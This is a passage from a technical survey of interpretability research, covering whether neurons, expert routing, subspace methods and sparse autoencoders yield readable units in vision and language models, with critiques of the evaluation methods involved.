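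Size alone doesn't explain the advantage of sparse routing. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 7 billion weights but uses only 1 billion for each token, and clearly beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its 7 billion. The advantage also seemed to grow as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of its eight experts per layer, did better than comparable dense models but noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128.

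### Cleaner neurons or narrower inputs?

Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had sorted the text before the probe began. Suppose a neuron responds to every closing bracket in LaTeX and equally often to French words. On a text with both, using it to detect brackets gives an F1 score of 0.67, because half of its responses are false alarms. If the router sends the neuron only LaTeX, the score is 1, even though its weights haven't changed.

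Filtering can also change the proportion of positive examples in the test. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive scores 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the original balanced set. Unless the examples are rebalanced for each expert, a high score may be due more to the router than to the neuron. Choosing the best expert makes this problem worse and gives models with sparser routing an extra advantage, since Qwen3 has 16 times as many experts per layer to choose from as Mixtral.

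Training on narrower inputs could still make an expert's neurons cleaner, so that each responds to fewer unrelated features. An expert that never receives French during training doesn't learn French words, which leaves its neurons fewer features to represent. But neurons can also look cleaner simply because the router filters the text they are tested on. To separate the two effects, one could probe the dense model on exactly the tokens that an expert receives, or run the expert on tokens that the router sent elsewhere. If the dense model's neurons look equally clean on the filtered text, routing has made the test easier without making the neurons cleaner.

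The distinction may matter less to someone interpreting the model. The expert processes only the tokens it receives, so a neuron with one meaning on those tokens is readable as long as the observer also knows which tokens the expert receives. Similarly, the neurons that respond to ripeness only when the shopper wants a snack are readable if the observer knows what the shopper wants.

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, and for most of them a second model could recognise the right text from the label with an F1 score above 0.8. Many experts had narrow functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or continuing the names of Iranian provinces and districts. On prompts written to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts, the matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the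 expected word. OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts for each token, so this mainly confirms that the label predicts the routing. The control, which used prompts written for other experts, is less informative. The router left the expert out 80% of the time on those prompts, but it leaves out an average expert 87.5% of the time anyway.

Much sparser routing doesn't guarantee that every unit has one clear meaning. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, shrank each expert to a single neuron, with 1,024 experts per layer and about 12 in use for each token. This design guarantees only that each expert reads along one direction and writes along one, although they call the experts "monosemantic by construction". Judged by the ten words each expert promotes most, about 15% of the experts had one clear topic, and 65% were still moderately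 polysemantic. Some of the clear ones affect the output as their word lists suggest. For example, blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23% on prompts about places.

These models have fewer than 85 million weights, and a list of promoted words is a different test from probing, so the result doesn't refute the trend that Herbst and colleagues found. But it does make it risky to assume the trend continues until every neuron has one meaning.

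*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) also uses single neurons as experts but removes their nonlinear function. Its largest models use less than 0.1% of their feed-forward weights for each token, and they predict text better than standard designs trained with the same computation. Once the router has chosen the neurons, the layer is a linear map fully determined by those neurons and their strengths. In a small model trained on children's stories, the combination of neurons chosen for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the one for "Max" resembled those for other names. The combination is the readable unit here, and Schug's examples don't test whether each neuron has a single meaning.

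Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with expert routing. If each token uses only some of the experts, the weights within an expert might not have to be as sparse to keep features from sharing weights. This would reduce the computation that now keeps weight-sparse models small.

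## Finding modules that no single neuron shows

A network can separate two functions even if every neuron takes part in both, because the functions may occupy different subspaces of the network's activity. Finding these subspaces requires searching many transformations of the activity. The more freedom the search has, the more likely it is to find a pattern that the network doesn't use. Researchers therefore need to compare each result with what the same search finds in a control that has no such subspaces.

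### Learning where to cut

Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activity h by a square matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first block should hold what the network needs for function A, the second what it needs for function B, and the third everything else. Without the third block, unrelated information would have to go into one of the other two.

The three levels of modularity allow Q to be a permutation, a rotation or a general linear map. Gradient descent can't search through permutations directly, so the researchers train an unrestricted matrix and alternately rescale its rows and columns until each sums to 1. This gives a soft assignment of neurons to positions, which they round to a strict one. For rotations, they use formulas that turn any matrix A into a rotation, such as the matrix exponential of A − Aᵀ. They build a general linear map from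 a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, and use a penalty to limit how unequal the stretches can be.

For recurrent networks with known tasks, they train Q together with two linear readouts. One must produce task A's answers from z_A alone, and the other must produce task B's answers from z_B alone. They then test the blocks by ablation on 500 new trials per task. At every time step, they transform the network's activity, set one block to zero, transform the activity back, and let the network continue.

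The dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the difference is negative. It approaches 1 only if removing each block destroys accuracy on its own task and leaves accuracy on the other intact.

### Tasks that separate and tasks that don't

The main test used 256-unit networks that had learned 11 of the tasks from the 2019 experiment on clusters. In one task of the pair, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it had to report the stronger of two stimuli.

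| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned permutation raised the tanh score only to 0.08, so a poor choice of units doesn't explain the failure at the first level. The tanh network separates the two tasks, but along directions that combine units. In the softplus network, whose activity can't be negative, the separation is visible in single units.

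Part of the rise from one level to the next comes from the method. The search for a rotation started from a grouping of the units, and the search for a linear map started from the learned rotation. The researchers also kept whichever version of Q did best on a rough estimate of the score. But these choices can't explain a jump from zero to 0.37 on new trials.

The method also fails, as it should, on two other pairs of tasks. In the second pair, one task was the other with a delay added. In the third, both tasks involved the same comparison, but only one required attention to a cue. The best score for either pair was about 0.05 across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits the researchers tried.

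Saha and colleagues then trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. A linear map separated the two judgements, but neither single units nor rotations did.

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Rest | 72% | 72% |

Guessing would give 50%. The smaller intended drop is 31 points and the larger unintended one is 4, which gives a score of about 0.28. Removing the third block harms both judgements equally, so the block seems to contain something they share and isn't just leftover noise.

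The same networks show that a direction can predict a signal well without being necessary for the task. The researchers used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion signal, and another for the colour signal. These directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks apparently spread the information they need over more than one dimension.

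### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Pretrained vision and language models have no pair of tasks to ablate, so Saha and colleagues used retrieval for these models instead. They trained Q to place images with the same content (one scene in different artistic styles) close together in the content block, and images with the same style (different scenes in one style) close together in the style block.

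The test set showed each of 100 new scenes in 100 new styles, so each image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. The researchers found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, images of the same style were 16.1 times as common among the neighbours in the style block as in the content block. Images with the same content were 5.3 times as common in the content block as in the style block. With a rotation, these ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with a permutation they were close to 1, meaning no separation. Most other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNet family showed little separation of style at any level.

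For language models, the pairs were either paraphrases or sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. With a linear map in Pythia-410M, the meaning block was 94% less accurate than the grammar block at finding a sentence with the same grammar, and the grammar block was 66% less accurate than the meaning block at finding a paraphrase. With a permutation instead, these gaps shrank to 33% and 16%. The grammar result is more surprising because paraphrases often share words, while sentences with the same template shared hardly any.

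These results show that the information can be separated, but not that the models process it separately. In some of the vision tests, the linear maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, compared with 2.6 times for the skewed code of position and brightness. Such a map can magnify a weak signal. Rotations can't, so the smaller ratios obtained with them are safer evidence.

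Human brain activity provides some support from outside the models. The style block predicted activity in the early visual cortex better than the content block did, and the content block was the better predictor in later areas that recognise objects.

### Unmixing a code without labels

Saha and colleagues have to know which functions they want to separate. Sometimes one can find the directions from the shape of the data, without labels.

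Suppose two neurons represent the cat and the bicycle in a code rotated by 45 degrees, and each object can appear at different strengths. If both objects are rare, most pictures contain at most one of them. In a plot of the two activations, pictures with only a cat fall along one line and pictures with only a bicycle fall along another, so we can find both directions without knowing what they stand for. This still works if the same two neurons represent three rare features, which produce three lines. But if two independent quantities follow the same bell curve, the plot is a round cloud and no direction stands out.

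This kind of unmixing is the second of three steps in a framework by Klindt and colleagues, which an earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), sets out in detail. The framework starts from identifiability, the question of whether the data allow only one answer. According to a theorem, a classifier with the lowest possible loss represents the variables behind its images through a linear map, even though the images depend on them nonlinearly. For example, the researchers found that a vision model's activity for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its activities for each object alone.

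The second step uses the earlier result from compressed sensing that about k log(M/k) neurons are enough for M features if at most k are active at once. Nobody has a list of the true features to check against, so the last step is to test whether people can make sense of the result, for instance by asking them to spot the word that doesn't belong in a group.

The steps don't yet form a complete argument. The theorem about classifiers assumes as many neurons as variables, while superposition means having fewer neurons than variables. The theorem also assumes that the variables are usually all present, while compressed sensing needs sparse ones. A plain sum also loses information about which properties belong together, since a blue triangle with a red square gives the same total as a blue square with a red triangle.

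Compressed sensing also requires the features' directions to be known. A sparse autoencoder has to learn them, and it computes its entries in one pass, using a matrix and a simple nonlinear function. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that an encoder this simple can't achieve the best possible recovery. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that recovery generally requires dictionary directions that aren't too similar, and that researchers know little about whether trained sparse autoencoders meet this condition.

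### What the recovery guarantee assumes

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, nevertheless proved that one way of training an SAE recovers every feature. It controls how often each entry is active by adjusting the entry's bias. The proof treats each activation vector as a sum of features with nonnegative strengths. According to the 2025 preprint, it also assumes that:

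- each vector contains only a few features, and each feature is often strong when present;
- the features are about equally common;
- their directions are random, and therefore nearly at right angles;
- of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature is well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

The last condition seems the hardest for language to meet. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached the limit of 1/16. With a million features, the limit would be one in a thousand. A feature for English text would exceed that, because it occurs with nearly every other feature of an English page.

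The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when they fail. Chen and colleagues applied an extended version to language models with up to 2 billion parameters. In the preprint's tests, the extended version found more consistent features across random starts than the popular TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. An older method that penalizes the sum of activations was even more consistent in three of four comparisons.

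*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that standard SAEs generally can't fully recover the true features unless those features are so sparse that an input hardly ever contains more than one.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution with a test on known features. The test stored 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Compressed sensing would require about 20 × ln(160), or 101, dimensions multiplied by an unknown constant, so the problem was probably close to the limit. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, but three other designs found almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in practice, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. These SAEs still explained 71% of the variance, so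 good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

### Accuracy, economy and single meaning

An SAE should reconstruct activity accurately, use few active entries and give each entry one meaning. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* shows that these goals conflict.

Suppose pictures can contain a cat, a bicycle and a helmet, and an SAE has only two entries. Each object that it misses or wrongly adds counts as one error. It could use one entry for the cat and one for the bicycle, and miss every helmet. Or it could replace the bicycle entry with one that stands for a bicycle and a helmet together. The merged entry removes an error whenever a bicycle appears with a helmet and adds an error whenever a bicycle appears without a helmet, so it is better if more than half of the bicycles appear with helmets.

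Merging two objects into one entry can reduce errors even when the objects are uncorrelated. If all three objects appear independently in 60% of pictures, leaving one out causes 0.6 errors per picture, while merging two causes 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Adding entries would reduce the advantage of merging, but limiting how many can be active restores it, because one merged entry counts toward the limit instead of two pure ones.

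The exact results hold for a simplified model in which concepts are either on or off and are at right angles to each other. In that model, an SAE can have mixed entries even when it reaches the best solution and the underlying concepts are perfectly separate. The mixed entries then reflect the training data and the SAE's limits more than they reflect the network.

### Features that lie on curves

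SAEs are also built on the assumption that a feature is a direction, and that more activity along it means more of the feature. The orientation of an object doesn't fit this assumption, because a full turn brings it back to where it started. A natural code for an angle θ is the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A readout along the first axis gives the same value for 30 and −30 degrees, so one direction can't represent the angle.

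An SAE can cover the circle with many entries, each responding to a small arc. If only one entry can be active at a time, keeping the error below 10% of the circle's radius takes 32 entries. Someone reading the dictionary would then find 32 features where the network has one variable. If two neighbouring entries can be active together, far fewer are enough, but then no single entry gives the angle.

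Klindt and colleagues accept that a linear description may fit such variables only approximately, and they point to extensions of compressed sensing that could still recover them. Saha and colleagues' blocks suit these variables better because a block with two or more dimensions can represent the whole circle.

### Do people find dictionaries clearer than neurons?

Despite these limits, dictionaries seem easier for people to read than neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 481 participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants had to recognise a common pattern in the images that most activated a unit, then pick it out in new images. They did better with dictionary entries than with neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

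ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when the researchers compared dictionary entries rather than individual neurons. They attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, which makes its neurons seem less interpretable than the code they belong to. Ranking models by how readable their neurons are could therefore be misleading.

The experiments measure whether a pattern is visually coherent, not whether the network uses it. They also rely on the images that activate each unit most, so a unit could appear coherent and still respond more weakly to unrelated things.

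### Readable features in random networks

An SAE can produce readable features even from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each feature from examples, and they scored each description by how well a model could use it to recognise where the feature was active. In many settings the random and trained models scored about the same, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

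The likely reason is that text is already sparse, in that each word is absent from most positions. A random network may preserve enough of that structure for an SAE to find it. The features support this explanation. In random models, most features responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas in trained models they covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. So the SAE may have described the random network correctly, but a high score would not be evidence of learned computation.

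Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They set either its feature directions or the patterns that activate its entries to random values and kept them fixed during training, or let the directions move only slightly. Across several SAE designs, these restricted versions scored close to fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted editing of the model (0.73 against 0.72).

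The SAE with slightly movable directions could still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This SAE's high scores show that a large restriction on what an SAE can learn hardly affects the usual scores, but they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

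### Could the search invent the structure?

The usual way to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm is to take the part of its activity that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables, replace it with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network passes this test for every algorithm if the search for variables can first apply any reversible transformation to the activity. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed perfectly on a task that requires working out which person in a sentence receives something.

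Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this result, but a linear readout can still fit random labels perfectly if the layer has more dimensions than there are examples. Saha and colleagues tested on new data throughout, which reveals this kind of overfitting.

They also checked whether their linear maps could create a separation by themselves. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average, while random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.001 and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. In the vision model, random content and style labels gave almost no separation. The method also correctly found no separation between an image's exact content and the digit it showed, since the content determines the digit.

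These controls rule out a map that can produce any split on demand, but they don't show whether the split comes from training or was already present in the input. For example, pictures in the same style share colours and textures, which a random network might preserve just as it preserves words. The controls don't include untrained models, so the researchers would have to repeat the retrieval tests on them to find out. Sutter and colleagues found that the transformation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the most informative comparison may be between the simplest maps that work before and after training.

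Only an intervention can show that the network uses the structure, and interventions have shown this for the recurrent networks. For the vision models, Saha and colleagues propose removing the content block and checking whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

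## What individual neurons in large language models do

Until 2025, most interpretability researchers thought single neurons in language models were mostly unreadable, because each seemed to respond to many unrelated things. So they studied features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar methods instead.

Two projects from 2023 supported this view. On Anthropic's 14-point scale, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata cites both figures but now argues the opposite. He started the OpenAI project and has since moved to Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products.

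Cammarata's essay and other work from 2026 involve three separate claims:

- only a few neurons matter for any one prediction;
- most neurons have a role that someone can describe;
- researchers can understand the network as a whole.

The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

### Looking inside the MLP instead of at its output

Part of the change comes from measuring in a better place. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers and 14,336 MLP neurons in each. Its neurons are gated, as in many current language models. Each one computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a value u, and its activation is

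a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

If g is well below zero, SiLU(g) is close to zero, and so is the neuron's activation. If g is well above zero, the activation is roughly g × u, which can be positive or negative. With g = 4 and u = −2, the activation is about −7.9. With g = −6 and u = −2, it is about 0.03. The MLP's second matrix, the down-projection, contains a fixed vector w for each neuron, and the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation.

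The MLP's total output has 4,096 coordinates, each a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations. Earlier circuit studies treated these coordinates as "neurons" and compared them with SAE features. But the coordinates don't form a privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect any of them to have a meaning. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down-projection, their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

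### The neurons behind a verb

The test was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. The researchers ranked the neurons by estimated importance, kept the top ones as the circuit and fixed all the others at their average activations. Let m be the gap between the model's scores for the right verb and the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

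(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the gap when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron fixed and 4.8 with only the circuit active, the faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also fixed the circuit and left everything else active. The same ratio should then be close to zero, because otherwise the circuit has left out neurons that can do the task.

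The result depends on how well the ranking works. Testing 459,000 neurons one by one would be slow, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. This estimate can be inaccurate when the functions between the neuron and the output are curved. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the sentence and a version with the opposite grammatical number ("The athletes…"). Arora and colleagues found this method noisy and slow.

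The researchers switched to RelP, which runs the model normally on a sentence, then works backwards from the output through a simplified version of the model. The simplified version treats SiLU as multiplication by the factor SiLU applied on that sentence, and likewise holds the attention weights and the normalisation fixed. Where the model multiplies two quantities, such as the gate and the value, RelP splits the credit equally between them. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. The researchers used the simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

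With RelP, about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's total, gave near-perfect results on both tests. A circuit of SAE features needs about as many units. Neurons have another slight advantage in this comparison, because an SAE reproduces the model's activity imperfectly and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

A circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed connections between them, but they had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness above 80%. By comparison, the quotation-mark circuit in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model had nine connections.

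### How much activity the model needs

Agreement is a narrow task, so the model might need many more neurons for ordinary text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay and also from Goodfire. For each token, they kept only the strongest activations in the experts the router chose and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

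The figure excludes an unpruned expert that processes every token. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that, with this expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed for the same loss to 12%. Dense models needed more, and even the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5%. So the models rely mainly on a minority of neurons for each token, but that minority is larger than the headline figure suggests.

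This doesn't show that the neurons have single meanings, because superposition also produces mostly inactive neurons. In the toy example where a cat and a bicycle each appeared in 10% of pictures and shared one unit with opposite signs, the unit's activation was zero for 82% of pictures. Removing the unit would have no effect on the network's output for those pictures, even though it stood for two unrelated objects.

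### Steps towards a state capital

To see what the neurons in a circuit do, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An earlier study of a different model had found features for separate steps in answering this question: recognising Dallas, working out that the state is Texas, and saying a capital, in this case Austin.

The circuit for the question contained 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the earlier study's steps. They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor to see whether the answer changed as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, but scaling the group for the general idea of a state did not.

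One neuron in layer 23 responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the wider set of 50 questions.

These interventions are good evidence that some neurons carry out recognisable steps, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the 23 neurons make up only 9% of it and the researchers selected them for their clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

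### Groups that recur across millions of texts

The researchers in these studies chose the tasks, but the model may not divide its work the way people do. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together, then asked what the groups do. All but one of their affiliations are with Goodfire.

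Researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages of web text, encyclopedia articles and mathematics. For each passage, they used gradients to estimate which five neurons in each layer most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. They set aside 17 neurons that are influential almost everywhere.

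The researchers then tested each group on new passages. They measured changes with the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A group explains some layers' contribution to a prediction if it passes three tests:

- **Necessity:** switching off the group's neurons in those layers changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
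- **Sufficiency:** keeping the group, along with the always-influential neurons, and switching off all the other MLP neurons in those layers changes it little (at most 0.2).
- **Layer necessity:** switching off the group as well, so that only the always-influential neurons remain, changes the prediction substantially.

The last test is needed because some layers hardly affect some predictions. Without it, any group in such a layer would count as sufficient.

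One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On passages ending in "an", the median effects were:

| Change to the six layers | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Switch off the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Switch off everything except four always-influential neurons | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-influential neurons | 0.053 |

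The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and ten of them nearly reproduce the model's prediction. Switching off only the six does more damage than switching off almost everything. The other neurons may push towards different words, which the group normally counterbalances, though the researchers didn't test this.

Switching off these neurons one at a time would not have revealed the group, because they can partly substitute for each other. On passages where the group passes the tests, removing any single neuron leaves the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Keeping only the neuron in layer 14 preserves most of the group's effect, with a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six are removed. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

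### What a coverage of 10% means

Using groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new passages, at least four layers for 8.7%, and at least twelve for 3.3%. These explanations cover only the MLP neurons in those layers at the last position of the text. The attention parts and all other layers work as usual.

Random groups reached 3%. The researchers tried thousands of groups on many combinations of layers, so some would pass by accident. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, and recommend testing every finding against explicit alternatives. The random groups are such an alternative, and they suggest that about three in ten of the explained passages could have been explained by accident.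 This estimate is rough because, according to the appendix, the random comparison was part of a separate, smaller experiment with one million passages.

The groups also mostly do simple things. A language model classified 42.3% of them as completing common phrases such as "make up", and 19.5% as raising or lowering the probability of a particular token. Only 3.7% were classified as retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic. These groups accounted for 2.9% of the passages explained by the classified groups, or well under 1% of all passages. In one example, removing a group of eight neurons changed the model's completion of "43 active cases (40 at the border and" from "three" to "four".

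The method could also have missed many groups. It examines only the last position, assigns each neuron to at most one group per run, and finds common behaviour more easily than rare behaviour. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training may dedicate small groups of neurons to frequent tasks that need exact answers, which would protect those tasks from interference. This would fit the toy models, where frequent and important features get more room, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the suggestion.

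### Were the famous examples misread?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the best-known evidence for unreadable neurons was a mistake. He had helped produce some of that evidence at OpenAI using InceptionV1, the image classifier whose curve neurons had encouraged early interpretability researchers.

One InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

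The other example led researchers to propose superposition in real networks. In 2020, Cammarata and his co-authors described a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car in a pattern across those neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that pattern. They published no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of none published since.

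This is a serious objection to the example, because storing a feature in an overlapping direction helps a network only if something later reads that direction. But the objection doesn't show that other networks lack superposition.

In his main experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He and his colleagues had found almost no readable neurons in the original network's last layer. He now considers 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable.

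He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that the small networks' neurons were coarser, not less readable. For example, a small network has a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks have a separate neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, the small networks should have had less readable neurons.

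Different kinds of real car share wheels, windows and outlines, so a small network can merge them into one broader category. The toy models couldn't have shown this because their features are predefined and have nothing in common. With too few neurons, those models can only drop features or let unrelated ones overlap.

The comparison is informative because size and data stayed the same, but "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and image classifiers may differ from language models. Other vision studies have found neurons less useful. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older classifier, principal components (the directions of greatest variation) gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. In the online experiments by Colin and colleagues, participants also found dictionary entries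 clearer than neurons in ResNet50, which is newer than InceptionV1. Better architecture therefore doesn't seem to make neurons the clearest units in every image network.

### How a neuron acquires unrelated inputs

Cammarata offers an alternative explanation for most apparent polysemanticity, which he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron first responds to one pattern, then also to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated features.

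Under superposition, almost any two features can share a neuron if they rarely interfere, whereas under recursive generalisation, a chain of related steps should connect them. Copies of the network saved during training should then show the neuron acquiring those steps in order. Cammarata says he has found this wherever he has looked, including in the least readable neurons of an InceptionV1 retrained with the original architecture.

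A determined observer can find a chain of connections between almost any two things. Cats and cars both have V shapes, but so do many other pairs of objects. A useful control would be to show judges pairs of inputs that activate the same neuron and pairs that activate different neurons, without telling them which is which, and ask them to look for connections. If they find connections equally often in both kinds of pairs, the chains tell us little about how the neurons formed.

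Even if the explanation is right, some neurons are still hard to read. If a neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", an observer who sees it activate is still unsure which one is present. But the mixture would not be arbitrary, so the observer might be able to work out the possibilities.

### How many jobs does one neuron have?

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a gated neuron can have two. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that a single main job explains about 90% of the poles, although many of these also have minor uses close to the main one. He thinks roughly 7% do two jobs that are related to each other, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

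We can't compare this directly with the 1.7% from 2023, since the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed. Cammarata also warns that the number depends on how one decides whether a neuron responds to one concept or two. His example is a neuron for the Titanic that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. One person might consider these part of the same concept, while another might call them separate concepts.

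In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) show how much the definition can matter. They use language models to collect every plausible pattern in the texts that activate a neuron, split these patterns into simple conditions and group similar ones. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Their method deliberately keeps details that Cammarata would probably treat as parts of one job, so both ways of counting could reasonably describe the same neuron.

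Tigges and colleagues try to make the count less subjective by looking at circuits. For each context, they trace which earlier components activate a neuron and which later components use its output. They then group the contexts by these connections and call each group a mode. Most neurons in their Qwen model have only one mode, or have one with far more causal effect than the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

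AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron's true role is "Colorado" but its description is "American states", the description would score well despite being much too broad, because few random passages mention any state.

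Simulation is a harder test. A model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers replace the real activations with these predictions. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the predictions undid 73% of the damage caused by removing it, where 100% is the most the method could have undone. This checks whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron, but it provides little evidence about weak activations.

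The agents could also use a neuron's description to write text that activated it more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token dataset. A description that only listed the neuron's known examples would probably not make this possible.

These results concern neurons inside experts, where the router has already sorted the text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't tested this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on token identity.

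### One neuron and two Johns

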